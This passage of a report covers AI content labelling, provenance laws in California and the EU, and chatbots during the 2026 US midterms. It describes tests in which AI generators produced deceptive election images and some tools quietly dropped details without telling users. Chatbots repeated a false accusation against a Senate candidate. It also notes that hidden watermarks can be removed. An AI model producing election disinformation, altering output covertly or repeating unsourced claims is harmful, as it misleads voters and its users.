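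Microsoft has not committed to following this advice. MIT Technology Review asked Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer and a co-author of the study, whether Microsoft would apply the recommendations across its platforms. According to The Decoder, Horvitz made no commitment, and a written statement said that product teams had taken part in the study and would act on its findings. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary that Horvitz co-wrote, says work is "already underway across our products" but does not list any changes.

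### Who attaches and displays credentials

Support for Content Credentials has grown a good deal since 2024. Microsoft counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates supporting them, although joining does not oblige an organization to mark or label anything. Microsoft's image generators, Google's Pixel 10 phone, and cameras such as the Nikon Z6 III, the Leica M11-P and the Canon EOS R1 support the standard. Google also has its own watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency tools.

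Social media platforms have been slower to show this information to users. In February 2026, the Microsoft team posted an image from Designer, with credentials attached, on several platforms. LinkedIn displayed the credentials icon automatically. In the team's examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader chose to declare the use of AI.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test of the platforms. In October 2025 it reported on 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

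The results of a second audit, in March 2026, were better but still poor. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about half |
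| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Microsoft's own network, LinkedIn, tied for the best result but still missed a third of the material. Some failures began with the generators. Meta did not appear to attach Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai site, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Platforms can therefore label AI content when the generator marks it in a form they recognize. The test cases were also fairly easy, since the files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output.

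The platforms have made changes since then. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a marketing company's guide for advertisers, reports that YouTube introduced automatic labels in May and that Meta began using C2PA data in June to detect content from other companies' AI tools. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July and says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, according to Make Influence (2026), another marketing site. The TikTok figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many AI videos went unlabelled.

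Public checking tools are patchy too. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### The laws that now require marking

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a law firm's guide published the next day, explains that the act applies to companies whose publicly accessible generators have more than a million monthly users. Their AI-made images, video and audio must carry a hidden mark that identifies the system and the date. The companies must also offer users a visible label and provide a free public tool for checking whether content came from their system. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Like the accord, the act does not cover text. Its scope may have changed since August.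 Legislators were then considering a bill, SB 1000, that would extend the act to generators of any size and drop the visible label.

From 1 January 2027, the act requires large platforms to detect provenance data and show users whether it identifies a file as AI-made or camera-captured. An amendment that the governor signed on 30 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), addresses sites that drop the manifest by barring platforms from knowingly stripping such data from uploads or downloads, to the extent technically feasible. Also from January, websites that offer AI systems may not knowingly provide ones that lack the required hidden marks. This should make unmarked open-source models harder to find but will not affect copies people already have. Camera makers must offer provenance marking on new devices from 2028.

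In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), and that deadline has also passed. Companies do not have to mark content that was in circulation before August (Cobalt, *Digital omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to label them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

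On 10 June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the law. The code calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the section on marking. X, Midjourney and Stability AI are not on the Commission's list, which is still being updated. The law applies to companies whether or not they sign. By signing, Microsoft accepted outside rules on marking, but it did not commit to following its own researchers' advice.

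Young and colleagues see several problems with such laws. They warn that attackers can use a public watermark detector, such as the tool California requires, to learn how to defeat the watermark, so companies need extra safeguards before making one public. They also worry that platforms will display manipulated, unsigned metadata, because the act covers any data that follows "widely adopted specifications", and Exif data may qualify. The September amendment kept that wording but requires platforms to tell users whether a file has a digital signature.

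The study objects most sharply to California's demand for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Novices can remove visible marks, and the study cites experiments in which researchers removed hidden ones almost perfectly with little loss of quality. This evidence supports the objection, though Microsoft has an interest in looser rules because it could have to pay the penalties. The act asks for such marks only "to the extent technically feasible", but people may still expect a permanence that no company can deliver. The study recommends that lawmakers require what already works and raise the standard as the technology improves.

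## Other abuses, new laws and the 2026 midterms

Smith's post of 13 February 2024 also covered fraud, bullying and fake pornography. It was vaguer about legislation than about most other subjects, but Microsoft gave details that July in a white paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*. Versions for the UK and the EU came later.

### What Microsoft asked of lawmakers

The paper divides the harm from AI fakes into fraud, child sexual abuse material, election content and intimate images made without consent. It describes a case in Hong Kong in which an employee joined a video call where his chief financial officer and several colleagues were all deepfakes, and the company lost $25 million.

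Microsoft's figures for the wider problem are less informative. Americans lost $2.7 billion to imposter scams in 2023, but the paper gives no figure for scams that used AI. The US clearing house for reports of child abuse material received 36 million reports that year, of which 4,700 were about AI-made material. Microsoft argued that this number could grow very fast, as total reports had since 2004, when there were about 112,000.

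The paper also cites a study in which ordinary adults correctly identified a deepfake video 46% of the time, while students at Carnegie Mellon University, many of them familiar with AI, did so 80% of the time. Training may therefore help, but the 46% result is a good reason not to rely on public education, the sixth of Smith's focus areas.

In the foreword, which Microsoft also published as a blog post, Smith picked out three requests:

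- Congress should pass a "deepfake fraud statute", a separate offence that federal and state prosecutors could use against AI scams.
- It should require AI providers to label synthetic content with "state-of-the-art provenance tooling".
- Federal and state laws on child abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images should cover images made with AI.

Of these abuses, lawmakers did the most about sexual imagery. In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and they had until May 2026 to set up a process for this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that the short deadline would push platforms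 to delete lawful material. By 2025, most states had also extended their laws on child abuse material to AI images.

By the end of 2025, Congress had passed neither of the other two, a federal labelling law and a fraud statute. California's AI Transparency Act now does much of what Smith wanted from the labelling law at state level. The lack of a new fraud statute probably matters less than it might seem, because stealing money with a cloned voice was already fraud. A new offence might make some prosecutions easier, but it would not help find the scammers, many of whom work from abroad.

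The fraud statute would have put no duty on the companies whose tools make the fakes. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, noted that the two federal bills OpenAI supports do not appear to burden AI developers either. Microsoft's labelling request, by contrast, would have bound Microsoft itself, though it would have been less of a burden on Microsoft than on some of its rivals because Microsoft was already marking its own AI images.

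### Intimate images and the misuse of Microsoft's tools

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that Bing was using data from StopNCII, a British charity's service for adults whose intimate images others have shared or threatened to share. Users compute a fingerprint of an image on their own device and submit only the fingerprint, not the image. Participating companies can then look for matches on their services. Microsoft said it had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August.

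Fingerprints work well for this task, as they do for finding known child abuse images. But the victim must first have a copy of the image, and someone with an image generator can make a new fake that matches nothing in the database. StopNCII can limit the spread of a particular image but may do little to stop the harassment behind it.

In April 2024 Microsoft also joined a set of child safety pledges for generative AI organized by the nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The white paper lists two further steps: joining Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about child abuse, and making Microsoft's PhotoDNA matching software more widely available.

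Microsoft's most aggressive action was a lawsuit filed in December 2024 by its Digital Crimes Unit, a team of lawyers and investigators. It accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and selling the access to others. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities. A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The lawsuit went well beyond the "rapid bans of abusive users" that Smith had promised in February 2024. The case also showed that the "sound architecture" he had described could fail for paying business customers, whose tools the Munich accord largely left out.

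### The accord lapses

The accord's commitments ended at the close of 2024. A roundtable on the subject took place at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, but the companies had no joint plan for the 2026 midterms like the one from 2024. Each company either published its own plan or published none.

In March 2026, Senator Warner tried to fill the gap with another letter to technology companies. In 2024 he had mostly asked what they were doing, but this time he recommended measures to prevent deceptive election content, limit its spread and make it less believable.

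By 10 June, when Bernard reviewed the companies' plans, primaries were under way. OpenAI and Anthropic had issued detailed statements, and Google had updated its elections page. The three had taken up different parts of the problem:

| Company | Voting information | AI-made media |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data from the nonprofit Democracy Works; results from the Associated Press | C2PA metadata, the SynthID watermark and a public checking tool |
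| Anthropic | Banners that send users to Democracy Works | Makes no image, video or audio generators |
| Google | Links to official sources | SynthID on its generative products; likeness detection for politicians on YouTube |

Google did not discuss what its image and video generators would refuse to make. Meta's statement covered labels and political advertising but not safeguards in Meta AI, its chatbot. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, the company behind Grok.

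The only Microsoft promises Bernard found were from before the 2024 election. He hoped that more companies would publish plans, since several had also published theirs late in 2024. Microsoft did so on 15 September, when it announced its safeguards for the midterms. This was seven weeks before the vote and six days after Richardson (2026) set out Google's safeguards in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*. Microsoft had made its February 2024 promises almost nine months before that year's US election.

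Microsoft (2026) revived "Check. Recheck. Vote.", a campaign it had created in 2024 to teach voters about deepfakes. The new version focused instead on how to use AI answers. It taught voters to visit the sources that a chatbot cites, compare them with others, and then rely on official information to vote. Lisa Reppell, who leads the company's work on information literacy, said that AI was "starting to change the way that people are finding information about the election". The new focus was a sensible response to how voters behaved, and it took Microsoft beyond the accord, which did not cover text.

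DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, reported on 20 October that senior congressional Democrats who oversee intelligence and elections wanted stronger safeguards from social media companies and AI developers. They were worried about false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

### What the tools would make

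*Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, a study the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026, tested whether such worries were justified. Larry Norden, who co-wrote it, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI plays some part in this.

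*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the study's three parts. In the first, researchers put common falsehoods about rigged machines, mass fraud and noncitizen voting to six chatbots, using material from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. All six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, but they made smaller mistakes. Anthropic's Claude rejected the idea that one bribed worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

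The results were much worse in the second part, where the researchers asked AI tools for deceptive election images, video and audio. Every tool they tested produced something convincing. The fakes included a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Some tools complied but left out the most incriminating detail without notifying the user, an omission Ahmed found easy to undo.

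Finally, the researchers showed chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had made. The center tested chatbots again after California's marking law took effect in August. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that most were not looking for the labels the law now requires, so these hidden marks are of little use to a voter who asks one of those chatbots about a picture.

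In October the center repeated its image tests on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, found real improvement only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered the test requests with cartoons where it had sometimes produced realistic fakes in the spring. OpenAI had also closed a gap between two versions of ChatGPT, one of which had been more permissive. Two generators had become worse. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images.

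OpenAI's change is the most useful result because it shows that a company can tighten these safeguards within months and still offer an image generator. The tests do not measure how often people ask for such pictures or whether anyone believes them. Fakes were also easy to make in 2024, but demand for them was low.

Ahmed's article gives no result for Microsoft's Copilot and reports no response to the findings from Microsoft or the other companies. Grok itself generated a reply to the effect that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. A chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence of what they are, but this one is consistent with Bernard's finding about xAI.

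### What chatbots told voters

Other tests support the center's more encouraging finding that chatbots resist well-known falsehoods. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. But Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged responses to 22% of the misleading claims, and Gemini did so for 18%.

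In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters from the US broadcaster NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot corrected the false premise.

AI products had more trouble with ordinary questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents a study of 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races from seven AI products, including Copilot. The products gave voters wrong and outdated information about voting and the candidates. Accuracy varied substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. The overall finding does not show how Copilot compared with the other products.

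These results are reasonably consistent. A chatbot can draw on years of published rebuttals to the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. A new deadline or change of candidate may appear on only a few pages, and older pages contradict it. Microsoft acknowledged this difficulty in its September announcement, writing that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context".

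### The fake video of James Talarico

Copilot ran into this problem five weeks later. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. Microsoft had connected the same group to the staged hit-and-run video about Kamala Harris in 2024.

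The next morning NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, repeated the false claim. Neither Microsoft nor Google replied to NewsGuard's request for comment. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by the former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt, argued that the chatbots had given the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

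Brandt attributed the failure to a data void, which occurs when people search for something that no reliable source has covered yet. For the first hours, almost everything online about the accusation came from those spreading it. That also explains why the same kind of product could do so well in NPR's test, which used a falsehood that fact-checkers had already debunked. Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them.

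Marking the video would not have prevented this. State-backed operatives can avoid or remove marks, and even a perfect mark would be lost once someone described the video in a post or article. The chatbots repeated the accusation in words. A label also doesn't settle whether an accusation is true, since someone could use AI to illustrate a real event. A visible label added quickly might have helped by making some of the 850,000 viewers more sceptical, but it would have done little for a voter who only read Copilot's answer.

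The accord would not have helped much either. The video clearly met the accord's definition of deceptive content, so in 2024 X would have been committed to addressing it. X did suspend the account, but only after a day. Copilot's answer fell outside the definition because it was text.

Brandt wanted AI companies to make their chatbots warn users when information on a subject is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. This seems the most promising remedy, because a system can detect that it has few reliable sources without determining whether a video is genuine. Microsoft's advice to voters would have helped with at least one of the false answers, because the sources that Google's AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. But few people check the citations under an answer that sounds certain, so companies can build that check into their products.

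Another operation that autumn used text. OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. According to Ahmed, the operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The accord would not have required companies to look for such stories.

### After the vote

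News outlets projected on 3 November that Talarico had won. Neither his victory nor Šimečka's defeat in Slovakia shows what effect the video or the recording had on voters. The AI companies were on alert by then. *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (Newton, 2026) called their approach "an old playbook", referring to the election teams that social media companies had run in earlier years.

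The overall amount of AI-made deception is still uncertain. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reported that NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms by 26 October. The count does not separate out claims that involved AI, so it cannot be compared with the counts of deepfakes from 2024.

The first reviews after the vote did not measure any effect on it. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote on 19 November about a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University days before the election. They concluded that "fundamental questions remain" about how reliable and effective AI is in elections. At the meeting, Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki presented research on election officials, who have too little money and expertise to keep up with what AI tools tell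 voters. They called for closer coordination between election officials, AI companies and civil society.
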